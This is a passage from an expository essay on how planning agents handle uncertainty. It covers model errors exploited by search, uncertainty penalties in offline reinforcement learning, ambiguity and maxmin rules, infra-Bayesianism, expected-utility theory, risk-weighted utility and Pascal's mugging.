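PlaNet compares 1,000 action sequences in each round of its search, but the last row probably exaggerates its problem. Many of those sequences are similar, so they share the same errors, and an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't favour any option. The curse is also weaker when one option is truly much better than the rest.

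On average, the agent does not underestimate the option it chooses. That option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is at most as high as the best option's. The agent therefore overestimates its choice by at least as much as it overestimates the best option, and its error on the best option averages zero.

An agent can overestimate the value of the option it picks and still choose sensibly. If all its estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is usually still the best choice. Its choices get worse when some estimates are noisier than others, as happened when Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search relied on value estimates for moves that MuZero rarely made.

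Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose paths in this area return 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent estimates a familiar path at 6, with a typical error of 1, and an unfamiliar path at 8, with a typical error of 3. Bayes' rule moves the agent from 4 towards each estimate by the fraction

prior variance / (prior variance + error variance).

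This is 1/2 for the familiar path and 1/10 for the unfamiliar one. The corrected values are 5 and 4.4, so the agent takes the familiar path. If the prior beliefs are accurate, the correction removes the curse. Ben-Haim objects that the agent may have no good way to get those probabilities.

### How search finds a model's mistakes

In these examples, the agent compares a fixed list of options, and prediction errors happen to make some of them look better than they are. The cross-entropy method also generates new options, by keeping the candidates with the best predictions and sampling more like them. Once it comes across an error that makes plans look good, it moves towards plans that exploit the error more. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) compares the resulting plans to adversarial examples, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks adjusted until an image classifier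 confidently labels it a cat.

One study ran planners on published world models and carried out the current plan after every round of search. In one task, an agent had to go through a door between two rooms. The plan's success rate fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though its predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them.

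Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the two-room task to the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the recorded images as in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in the agent's position, and the search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. The faulty model's error on ordinary test data had looked normal.

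Limiting the actions to the range in the recordings raised success to 52% on this task but lowered it on two others. In one of those, which required a robot arm to move a cube, the bad plans mostly combined ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicted. Predicted distance from the goal was barely better than chance at identifying which plans would fail, because the search had selected both kinds of plan for realistic-looking futures that end at the goal.

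Their own remedy is a small extra network that looks at two consecutive predicted states and infers how much movement would normally connect them. If a plan tells the trolley to move 10 metres but the predicted states look only 5 metres apart, the planner penalises the plan. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76% without changing the world model, and added at most about 3% to planning time. It did not significantly help planners that had few of these failures. Acting and then replanning also made up for many of the failures. When each search ran for only ten rounds and the planner made a second plan, it succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it.

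### Errors along a rollout

Small errors can ruin a long rollout because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose a model misplaces the trolley by 1 centimetre at every step, always in the same direction. If earlier errors carry over unchanged, the prediction is off by 50 centimetres after 50 steps. If they instead grow by 10% at each step, it is off by more than 11 metres.

Talvitie's *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* shows how a flaw that looks harmless can have this effect. In a simple golf game made of black and white pixels, the agent has to time its shot so that a sliding cover is over a pit when the ball arrives. The model predicted each pixel from a patch of the image around it, but the patch was slightly too small to show whether the ball was about to bounce off a wall. As a result, the model sometimes added a stray black pixel beside the ball. No real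 image had contained one, so the model had never learned what should follow. The rest of the rollout became noise, and the planner did no better than random play.

Talvitie then added the model's own flawed images to its training data, each paired with the real image that should have come next. This trained the model to remove stray pixels. Its one-step predictions were no more accurate than before, but the agent played almost perfectly. The method doesn't suit most worlds with randomness, where a predicted image can differ from the recorded one without being wrong.

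### Penalties for unfamiliar territory

PETS scores each sequence of actions by its average reward over 20 rollouts split among five networks, so a mistake by one network has less influence. On a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as much experience as one leading model-free method and less than a hundredth as much as another. A version with a single network that ignored uncertainty did worst in most tests.

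An average can still mislead. Suppose all five networks predict a return of 5 for an ordinary plan. For a strange plan, four predict 2 and one predicts 20, so the average is 5.6 and the agent picks the strange plan. But the predictions for the strange plan have a standard deviation of 7.2, compared with 0 for the ordinary plan. If the agent subtracts half the standard deviation from each average, the strange plan scores 2 and the ordinary plan still scores 5.

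Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a penalty of this kind in offline learning, where an agent has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more data to correct its model. Their agent uses background planning to maximise a reduced reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never too small and λ is large enough, a policy's expected return in this pessimistic model is never higher than in the real world. In practice, nobody knows the true error. MOPO uses the variance that the networks predict, which comes without that guarantee.

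In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) divide situations sharply into known and unknown. If an imagined trajectory reaches an unknown situation, it goes to a state called HALT and collects a large negative reward from then on. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty is more flexible because it lets the agent pass briefly through unfamiliar situations and return to familiar ones. With either method, the agent may never take the best route if that route starts with an action that no recording contains. Kidambi and colleagues prove a bound on how far their agent can fall short of the best policy, and the bound is looser the sooner that policy would reach an unknown situation.

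These penalties also depend on knowing where the model is unreliable. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that poor uncertainty estimates often make performance worse. In the two-room task, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement between five models, which raised success to 61%, compared with 76% for their own check. All five models had learned from the same mislabelled recordings, so they probably shared some mistakes, which a planner can't detect from disagreement.

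Even so, the approach has spread to robotics. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted MOPO for real robots. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) used the same set-up with a simulated four-legged robot. Without a penalty for uncertainty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states, and a stronger penalty reduced both.

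An agent that can still collect data may instead want to seek out situations where it does not trust its predictions. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses disagreement between sampled predictions to guide exploration, for the same reason that the agent at the junction gained from trying the right path.

### How long to trust a rollout

Another defence is to keep rollouts short. In a common design, the agent starts many rollouts from recorded states and runs each for only a few steps, so errors have little time to build up. It uses a stored value estimate for everything after those steps.

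*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) points out that this agent relies less on its model by relying more on its value estimates, which tend to be too high for actions missing from the recordings. In a rollout of H steps, the final value estimate is multiplied by γ^H, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and the estimate is 100 too high, about 95 of that error remains after a 5-step rollout, compared with about 13 after a 200-step rollout.

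The agent NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty. It learns 100 models, treats them as equally likely and maximises the average return across them. Its policy has a memory, so it can find out during an episode which models fit. A rollout stops only when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, and rollouts often lasted hundreds of steps. When the researchers lowered this limit to a level that a tenth of the recorded data exceeded, the average score on 12 simulated movement tasks fell from 80 to 23.

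With its usual limit, NEUBAY scored close to the best cautious method on those 12 tasks, 80.1 against 83.6, but did much worse on a set of mazes, 28.8 against 64.9. It compared best with cautious methods when the recordings were poor, since an agent that sticks to familiar actions can't improve much on bad examples. When the recordings were decent but covered few situations, cautious methods usually did better. On one such dataset, from a hopping robot, adding a penalty to NEUBAY nearly doubled its score.

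### Passing control between habit and planning

An agent that doubts its plans can also fall back on its habits. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, that brains do this. In their model, a planning system and a habit system each estimate an action's value and the variance of that estimate, and the brain uses the estimate with the lower variance. If planning values the left path at 2 with a variance of 1, and habit values it at 8 with a variance of 4, the brain uses planning's estimate, even though it is lower. The variance measures only the animal's uncertainty about the action's value, not the randomness of the reward, so if an animal knows for certain that a reward comes half the time, its estimate has no variance.

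Planning and habit become unreliable for different reasons. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one new observation of a state immediately affects the value of every route that leads to it. But each step of the search adds some computational error. Looking up a habit avoids this error, but habits take more experience to learn. In simulations, planning therefore controlled behaviour early in training, and habit later took over actions further from the reward. Planning kept control of the last action before the reward. It also kept control when there were two actions and two foods, because the agent then had less experience of each.

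Rats show much the same pattern. Long training can stop them from adjusting when a food is devalued, as in the lever experiments, but not if they have learned two actions for two different foods. They also seem to keep adjusting their final move to the food tray, though Daw and colleagues find this evidence less persuasive.

The theory explains the direction of these results better than their size, and it assumes the computational error instead of measuring it. It also treats the two systems as separate for simplicity. Later brain scans of people doing the two-step task showed both kinds of prediction in one region, which makes a strict separation less likely.

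A practical difficulty is that an estimate can also have low variance and still be wrong. On the morning after the food spoils, the habit of going left looks very reliable because it is based on hundreds of good trips. The theory partly allows for this by having both systems assume that the world may change, so old experience gradually counts for less and neither system ever becomes completely certain.

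### Bets without probabilities

NEUBAY and the Bayesian correction both need probabilities for the possible worlds, and sometimes an agent has no good basis for assigning them. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows why this might matter. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

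| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest possible expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more likely than black, and the second requires black to be more likely than red, since yellow is in both bets. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. An agent that averages over the possible urns is neutral about ambiguity. If it treats black and yellow alike, it gives each colour a probability of 1/3 and is indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

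### Planning for the worst

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a rule that fits Ellsberg's choices. The agent has a set C of probability distributions instead of just one. It calculates each action's expected utility under every distribution in C, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and takes the action with the highest minimum:

a* = argmax over a of ( min over p in C of E_p[utility of a] ).

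If C includes every possible mix of black and yellow, the agent compares the figures in the last column of the table. It bets on red in the first pair and on "black or yellow" in the second.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this maxmin rule from conditions on an agent's preferences, one of which allows the agent to value hedging. A bet on either black or yellow could have no chance of winning. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets, it has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever is in the urn.

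Cautious planners apply a similar rule to world models. Ni and colleagues describe many of them as maximising the return under the worst or nearly the worst model consistent with the data. According to Zidan and colleagues, the RAMBO method does this directly by training the world model to make the policy do badly while keeping the model's predictions plausible.

Bayesians object that the maxmin rule is far too cautious. Suppose one plan returns 100 under 99 of the agent's models and 0 under the last, while another plan returns 1 under all of them. The rule picks the second plan because it judges each plan only by its return under the worst model, however improbable that model is. If C is so broad that every plan could end in disaster, the rule can't distinguish between them.

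Caution can also prevent learning. At the junction with the orchard or the field, trying the right path once and then switching has a worst-case expected return of 45 over ten trips, compared with 50 for always going left. A maxmin agent that considers both possibilities therefore never tries the right path, and misses the average return of 72.5 that trying it would bring.

Defenders reply that C doesn't have to include everything the agent can imagine. If the agent is sure that at least 20 of the balls are black, its worst-case expected payoff from a bet on black is 20/90 × $100, or about $22. It still prefers red, but it would pay $20 for the bet on black. Narrowing C makes the rule less extreme, but the agent now has to justify its choice of C, which can be as hard as justifying a single probability distribution.

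### Choosing by similarity

Gilboa and Schmeidler's case-based decision theory, published in 1995, does without probabilities altogether. The agent remembers cases, each made up of a problem, an action and a result. When it faces a new problem p, it scores each action by adding up the results of that action in past problems q, weighted by how similar each one is to p:

U(a) = Σ similarity(p, q) × utility(result),

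summed over the remembered cases in which the agent took action a. The agent measures utility from an aspiration level, which is the result it would consider just good enough. An action it has never tried scores 0.

Suppose it is raining at the junction and the aspiration level is a return of 5.

| Remembered case | Return | Similarity to today | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, dry day | 10 | 0.2 | +1.0 |
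| Left, dry day | 10 | 0.2 | +1.0 |
| Left, wet day | 0 | 0.9 | −4.5 |
| Right, wet day | 6 | 0.9 | +0.9 |

Left scores −2.5 and right scores 0.9, so the agent goes right. It would go left if it used an ordinary average, which is 6.7 for left and 6 for right. If the aspiration level were 7, right would score −0.9 and left −5.1, so the agent would try a third path it had never taken, which would still score 0. Raising the aspiration level therefore makes the agent more likely to explore instead of repeating what has worked.

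Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this formula from conditions on preferences, as they had done with maxmin, which gives choice by experience a formal basis. The theory needs a measure of similarity, but no world model or list of possible worlds. A poor measure will mislead the agent just as a poor model would. If the agent treated wet and dry days as identical, it would score left at 5 and right at 1 and go left in the rain.

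Real memories are also not always enough. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a driver who reaches the airport by one of two roads and then learns that the other was closed. She should take the same road next time even if her trip was disappointing, but she has no memory of being stuck on the closed road. They therefore let the agent store hypothetical cases, such as "if I had taken the other road, I would not have arrived". To create such a case, the agent must predict the result of an action it didn't take, which requires a world model.

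### Changing plans halfway

Bayesians also object that maxmin can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and will announce whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $100; otherwise, the agent must bet on red or black. Before the announcement, planning to bet on black is the same as betting on "black or yellow", with a worst case of $67, while planning to bet on red is the same as betting on "red or yellow", with a worst case of $33. So the agent plans to bet on black.

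Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in C, the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of red between 1/3 and 1. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches to red, even though its plan already covered this announcement. It might even pay to avoid hearing the announcement so that it could keep to its plan. A Bayesian with a single probability distribution would have no reason to switch.

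In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that a maxmin agent avoids such reversals if its set of distributions has a certain structure. But in this example, that structure rules out the preferences Ellsberg described.

Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses a different update. The agent keeps track of what its plan would have earned if the ball had been yellow, even after it learns that the ball isn't yellow. For each possible urn, it counts the balls that would have won under each plan.

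| Contents of the urn | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| 30 red, 60 yellow | 90 winning balls | 60 winning balls |
| 30 red, 60 black | 30 winning balls | 60 winning balls |
| Worst case | 30 | 60 |

Black remains the better choice, so the agent sticks to its plan. But its decision now depends on money it could have won in a situation it knows did not happen, and some people will find that as strange as the reversal.

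Kosoy and Appel mainly wanted to describe agents that live in a world too complicated for them to model completely. An ordinary Bayesian agent can learn reliably if one of its hypotheses describes its observations completely and correctly, but this is unrealistic if the world contains the agent itself or others just as complex. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, "there is food on every even-numbered day" doesn't specify what happens on odd-numbered days, and it corresponds to the set of all probability distributions in which the even-numbered days have food. The agent assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified.

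The agent can also assign ordinary probabilities to several of these hypotheses and learn which fit, which partly answers the objection that it is too cautious. If the orchard and the field are separate hypotheses with a probability of 1/2 each, the agent values trying the right path at 72.5 and takes it. If both belong to one hypothesis, the agent assumes the worse case, the field, and stays on the left. Its designer still has to decide which uncertainties the agent should average over and which to guard against. Infra-Bayesianism also remains mainly a mathematical theory, and finding the worst case for every hypothesis could take far more computation than calculating an ordinary average.

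## Is the highest average the right guide for a decision made once?

Even an agent that knows the odds exactly can have reason not to choose the option with the highest average return. Suppose it can either take 40 for certain or toss a fair coin and get 100 for heads and nothing for tails. The toss has an expected return of 50, so an agent that maximises expected return will toss the coin. But if the agent faces this choice only once, it has a 50% chance of getting nothing, which is 40 less than the sure payment.

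### The long-run argument

The oldest defence of averages relies on repetition. By the law of large numbers, if an agent repeats the same gamble and the results are independent, the probability that its average payoff is close to the expected payoff approaches 1 as the number of gambles grows. Over 100 tosses, the average lies between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, and the tosses pay more in total than 100 sure payments of 40 about 97% of the time.

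The law is about many tosses, though, and is no reason to treat a single toss as if it paid 50. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, lists three objections to the long-run argument. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and the possible outcomes are different each time. The results of repeated choices may not be independent, as when one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. And even an endless series of tosses could come up tails every time, because an outcome with a probability of 1 is not quite guaranteed.

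The highest average can still be a reasonable guide to a one-time decision if the agent makes thousands of other decisions, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out across them. This works as long as the decisions are largely independent and none is much bigger than the rest. If an agent bets 100 on each of 99 coin tosses and a million on one more, winning all 99 small bets would recover only 9,900 of a million lost. The argument also assumes that payoffs add up, whereas gains and losses multiply when money is reinvested from one bet to the next.

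### An argument without repetition

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a defence that does not depend on repetition. They considered an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with their probabilities, and set four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
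- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same.

They proved that any agent meeting these conditions chooses as if it had given each outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the lottery with the highest expected utility.

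We can find an agent's utilities by asking it to compare lotteries. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0 and the utility of getting 100 be 1. We then ask what chance of getting 100, and otherwise nothing, would be as good as a sure 40. If the agent answers 63%, a sure 40 has a utility of 0.63. A fair coin toss for 100 or nothing has an expected utility of only 0.5, so the agent takes the 40. In this single choice, it maximises expected utility by turning down the higher expected return.

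Expected return averages the payoffs, while expected utility averages how much the agent values them. Maximising either one is sure to lead to the same choices only if utility rises in a straight line with the payoff. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent should maximise expected money or reward. It supports the usual objective of reinforcement learning only if the designer values every gamble the agent might face at its average reward, so that a coin toss between a reward of 100 and nothing is exactly as good as a sure reward of 50.

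Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived them from preferences as well. An agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows must consider rain more likely. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences meet his conditions acts on a single set of probabilities and maximises expected utility. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same result unless some event happens, the agent should choose between them by looking only at their results if it does happen. The usual choices with Ellsberg's urn break this principle, because the yellow balls pay the same amount in both bets of each pair.

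These theorems are only as convincing as their conditions. Savage's proof also requires the agent to have preferences about acts that could not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that brings total bliss to everyone in every state of the world, including those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity. But most of the dispute about single choices concerns independence and the sure-thing principle. Some people think a cautious agent should judge one part of a gamble by how it combines with the other parts, and both conditions rule this out.

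### The bet that Samuelson's colleague refused

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered his colleagues over lunch. They could call a coin toss and win $200 if they were right or lose $100 if they were wrong. One colleague refused, explaining that "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would accept if Samuelson promised him 100 such bets, since he would then be almost sure to come out ahead.

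Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility can't make both choices, provided he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, presents the argument by working backwards from the last bet. Whatever the colleague has won or lost after 99 bets, he will refuse the hundredth. Since he knows this, the 99th is in effect his last bet, so he will refuse that one too. By the same reasoning, he will refuse every earlier bet, including the first.

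Taking more bets makes an overall loss less likely, as the colleague had noticed, but it also increases the largest possible loss. Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked to divide the original bet into 100 small ones.

| Offer | Expected gain | Chance of losing money | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, $200 against $100 | $50 | 1 in 2 | $100 |
| 100 bets, $200 against $100 | $5,000 | 1 in 2,300 | $10,000 |
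| 100 bets, $2 against $1 | $50 | 1 in 2,300 | $100 |

Samuelson also considered the rule the colleague seemed to be using, to pick whichever option will probably leave you better off. This rule can make your choices circular. Suppose X has a 51% chance of winning $1 and otherwise loses $100, Y does nothing, and Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and otherwise wins $100. Under the rule, you would choose X over Y and Y over Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z does better than X 74% of the time, so you would also choose Z over X.

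The theorem applies only to someone who would refuse the bet at any wealth in the relevant range. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth doesn't meet this condition. If it has $100, it refuses, because the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √300 ≈ 8.7, compared with √100 = 10 for refusing. If it has $1,000, it accepts, because accepting has an expected utility of 32.3 and refusing 31.6. Someone who did meet the condition would need a very strange utility function. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, calculates that after he had become $2,000 richer, another dollar could be worth at most 0.2% as much to him as one of the dollars he now fears losing.

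The psychologist Lola Lopes argued in 1981 that the long-run average is a poor guide to the short run. Her example was the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The game pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected payout (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), so the total is infinite. Judged by that average, selling the game for $100 is a terrible business, but Wedell and Böckenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, report that Lopes simulated 100 such businesses, each selling a million games, and 90 of them were in profit at the end.

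The simulation shows that expected money can be a bad guide even over a million repetitions, but it is a weaker objection to expected utility. An owner whose utility levels off as losses grow, perhaps because bankruptcy limits what she can lose, could sell the game and still maximise expected utility. Separately, in a later passage that Stefánsson quotes, Lopes called the colleague's choices "eminently sensible" and counted it against expected utility theory that the theory implies they are irrational.

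Tversky and Bar-Hillel replied to Lopes in *Risk* (1983). They defended expected utility as a standard for rational choice and explained the colleague's preferences psychologically. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by their total wealth, and a shift in that point can reverse a preference. The colleague may have seen one bet as a threat to the money he already had, and 100 bets as a nearly certain gain. This would explain his choices without showing that they were rational.

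Stefánsson traces the disagreement to one assumption in the proof, that if the colleague would refuse a second bet whether he won or lost the first, he must prefer one bet to two. A package of two bets loses money only a quarter of the time, while a single bet loses money half the time. Once the first coin has landed, the second bet is a single bet again and the advantage of the package is gone. Someone who cares about the risk of the whole package can therefore reject the assumption. Stefánsson concludes that the proof begs the question against people who think such caution can be rational.

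### One play or a hundred

Psychologists have tested whether people choose differently when they can play a gamble more than once. Keren and Wagenaar (1987), in *Violation of utility theory in unique and repeated gambles*, studied patterns of choice that no utility function can explain. In the best known of these, the certainty effect, many people prefer a sure $60 to an 80% chance of $100, but prefer a 20% chance of $100 to a 25% chance of $60. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that the utility of $60 is more than 0.8 times that of $100, and the second implies that it is less. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so these choices violate the independence condition.

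Keren and Wagenaar used a 99% chance instead of complete certainty. The effect appeared when people imagined playing once and disappeared when they imagined playing ten times. A similar effect with very small chances disappeared at 100 plays. The researchers concluded that violations of utility theory in gambles played once don't necessarily carry over to repeated ones.

The difference was weaker in later experiments. *Persistence of common-ratio effects* (2016) reports seven studies, and in six of them the same people faced both versions of a choice.

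| Inconsistent choices | One play | 10 or 100 plays |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 56.3% | 48.1% |
| Effect with very small chances | 61.1% | 47.0% |

Both patterns were less common in repeated play, but nearly half of the participants still showed them, even though the researchers had tried hard to make the repetition obvious. In two of the studies, the number "ONE HUNDRED" appeared 34 times.

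Wedell and Böckenholt found a similar reduction in another inconsistency. People often choose a bet with a likely small prize over a bet with an unlikely large one, yet ask a higher price to sell the second bet. Of 54 students who did this at least once, 63% did it less often when they would play each bet ten times, and 15% did it more often.

These results show that people treat a unique choice differently from a repeated one, but not whether they should. Keren (1991), in *Additional tests of utility theory under unique and repeated conditions*, points out that utility theory is supposed to be independent of long-run considerations. Defenders of the theory can say that repetition helps people see what they should have done the first time, while critics can say that people find its advice convincing mainly when they expect to face the same choice many times.

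### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed an alternative to expected utility theory in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) gives two reasons someone might prefer one cup of coffee to a coin toss between two cups and none. One person can't tolerate more than one cup, so the second is worth nothing to her. Another would enjoy both cups equally but doesn't want to risk having none. Expected utility theory has to describe both people as valuing the second cup less than the first, which is wrong about the person who would enjoy both equally.

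Buchak separates the two reasons by adding a risk function r. We list the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2 to n.

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, the least it can get, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability p. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a one-half chance is weighted by only one quarter.

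For the coin toss, let utility equal the payoff. The worst outcome is 0, and the chance of getting 100 more is 1/2. The agent squares that probability, so it values the toss at 0 + (1/2)² × 100 = 25 and takes the sure 40 instead.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a square-root utility function would also value the toss at 25 if it had no other wealth, since 0.5 × √100 = 5 = √25. But if both agents already had 1,000, Buchak's agent would still value the toss at 25, while the square-root agent would value it at about 49 and take it, because the payoffs would be small compared with its wealth.

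With the same risk function and utility equal to money, the rule reproduces both of the colleague's choices.

| Number of bets | Expected money | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,005 |

The rule can also accommodate the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function fits both preferences under ordinary expected utility. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. With r(p) = p², the rule values the first pair at 0.02 and 0.012 and the second pair at 1 and 0.99, matching both preferences.

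The main objections arise because Buchak's agent, like a maxmin agent, can abandon a plan halfway. Suppose the agent gets 100 if a first coin toss lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between the sure 40 and a second toss for 100. Before the first toss, planning to toss again gives a 3/4 chance of 100, which is worth (3/4)² × 100 = 56.25. Planning to take the 40 is worth 40 + (1/2)² × 60 = 55, so the agent plans to toss again. But if the first coin lands tails, it values the second toss at 25 and takes the 40. If it foresees this, it would pay up to 1.25 before the first toss to commit itself to tossing again.

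The agent could stay consistent by making the best overall plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Thoma argues that this creates a different problem, because most people face a long series of small risks and a resolute agent should evaluate them together. The table shows that an agent that refuses a single bet then accepts a package of three, and that over a long series its choices are nearly the same as those of someone who maximises expected utility. Buchak's rule therefore justifies refusing a small bet only if the agent ignores the other bets it expects to face.

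Wilkinson (2021) argues in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that long-run arguments of this kind do not defeat theories that allow for risk aversion. Such arguments are weaker for a decision whose stakes exceed all the others combined, because the small bets can't make up for a large loss. Buchak (2017) defends the theory in *Replies to Commentators* against related criticisms, including one about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

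Extra caution can also lead to disturbing advice. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew considers people who judge actions by the total good in the far future. A long future would probably be good but might be terrible. If these people give enough extra weight to the terrible possibilities, they may conclude that an early end to humanity is better than risking a long future. Pettigrew argues that they should still use a risk-sensitive rule if their other assumptions are right, though many people would give up one of those assumptions instead.

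### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

The highest average is least convincing as a guide when almost all of the expected value comes from an outcome that almost certainly won't happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But if he gives the promise a probability of one in a quadrillion, the mugger only has to promise something worth more than a quadrillion wallets. As long as Pascal's utility has no upper limit and he doesn't lower the probability fast enough as the promise grows, he maximises expected utility by handing over the wallet.

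One way out is to put an upper limit on utility, so that beyond some point larger promised payoffs add almost no utility. Another is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the payoff. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the eighteenth century as a solution to the St. Petersburg game, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death because they keep paying for gambles they never win.

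The proposal needs a threshold, and any number looks arbitrary. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such a man doesn't worry about. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and he allows other people to choose differently.

The results also depend on how we describe the outcomes. Each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so an agent that treated each order as a separate outcome would ignore all of them. The agent has to group the outcomes before it applies the threshold, for example by how much they pay.

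Small risks can also add up. An agent with Buffon's threshold could ignore a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every day and have a 63% chance of dying within 10,000 days. In 2016, Yoaav Isaacs argued that an earlier version of the proposal either violates dominance reasoning or permits arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. A defender can apply the threshold to the agent's whole plan instead of to each act, but the agent then has to know which future risks to include.

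Every method of refusing to chase tiny chances has a drawback. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate this with a person who has a ticket for one more year of life. She can swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9% and immediate death otherwise. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and her chance of getting them by 0.999. Every swap looks attractive, but if she keeps swapping, her chance of survival falls to about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 swaps and to less than 1 in 10²¹ after 50,000. If she stops somewhere, she turns down a tenfold gain because of a tiny drop in probability. If she thinks every swap is an improvement but the last ticket is worse than the first, her preferences are not transitive. Any rule for choosing leads to one of these three results.

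Some gambles don't have an average to maximise. The Pasadena game uses the same coin tosses as the St. Petersburg game, but its payoffs alternate between gains and losses. The payoffs multiplied by their probabilities form the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which can add up to any number depending on the order of the terms. The Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game for every result, so it is obviously better, but expected utility can't rank the two. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that our evidence about the value of the future supports a probability distribution with the same kind of problem, and proposes an extension of expected value theory to deal with it.

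### Dominance and background risk

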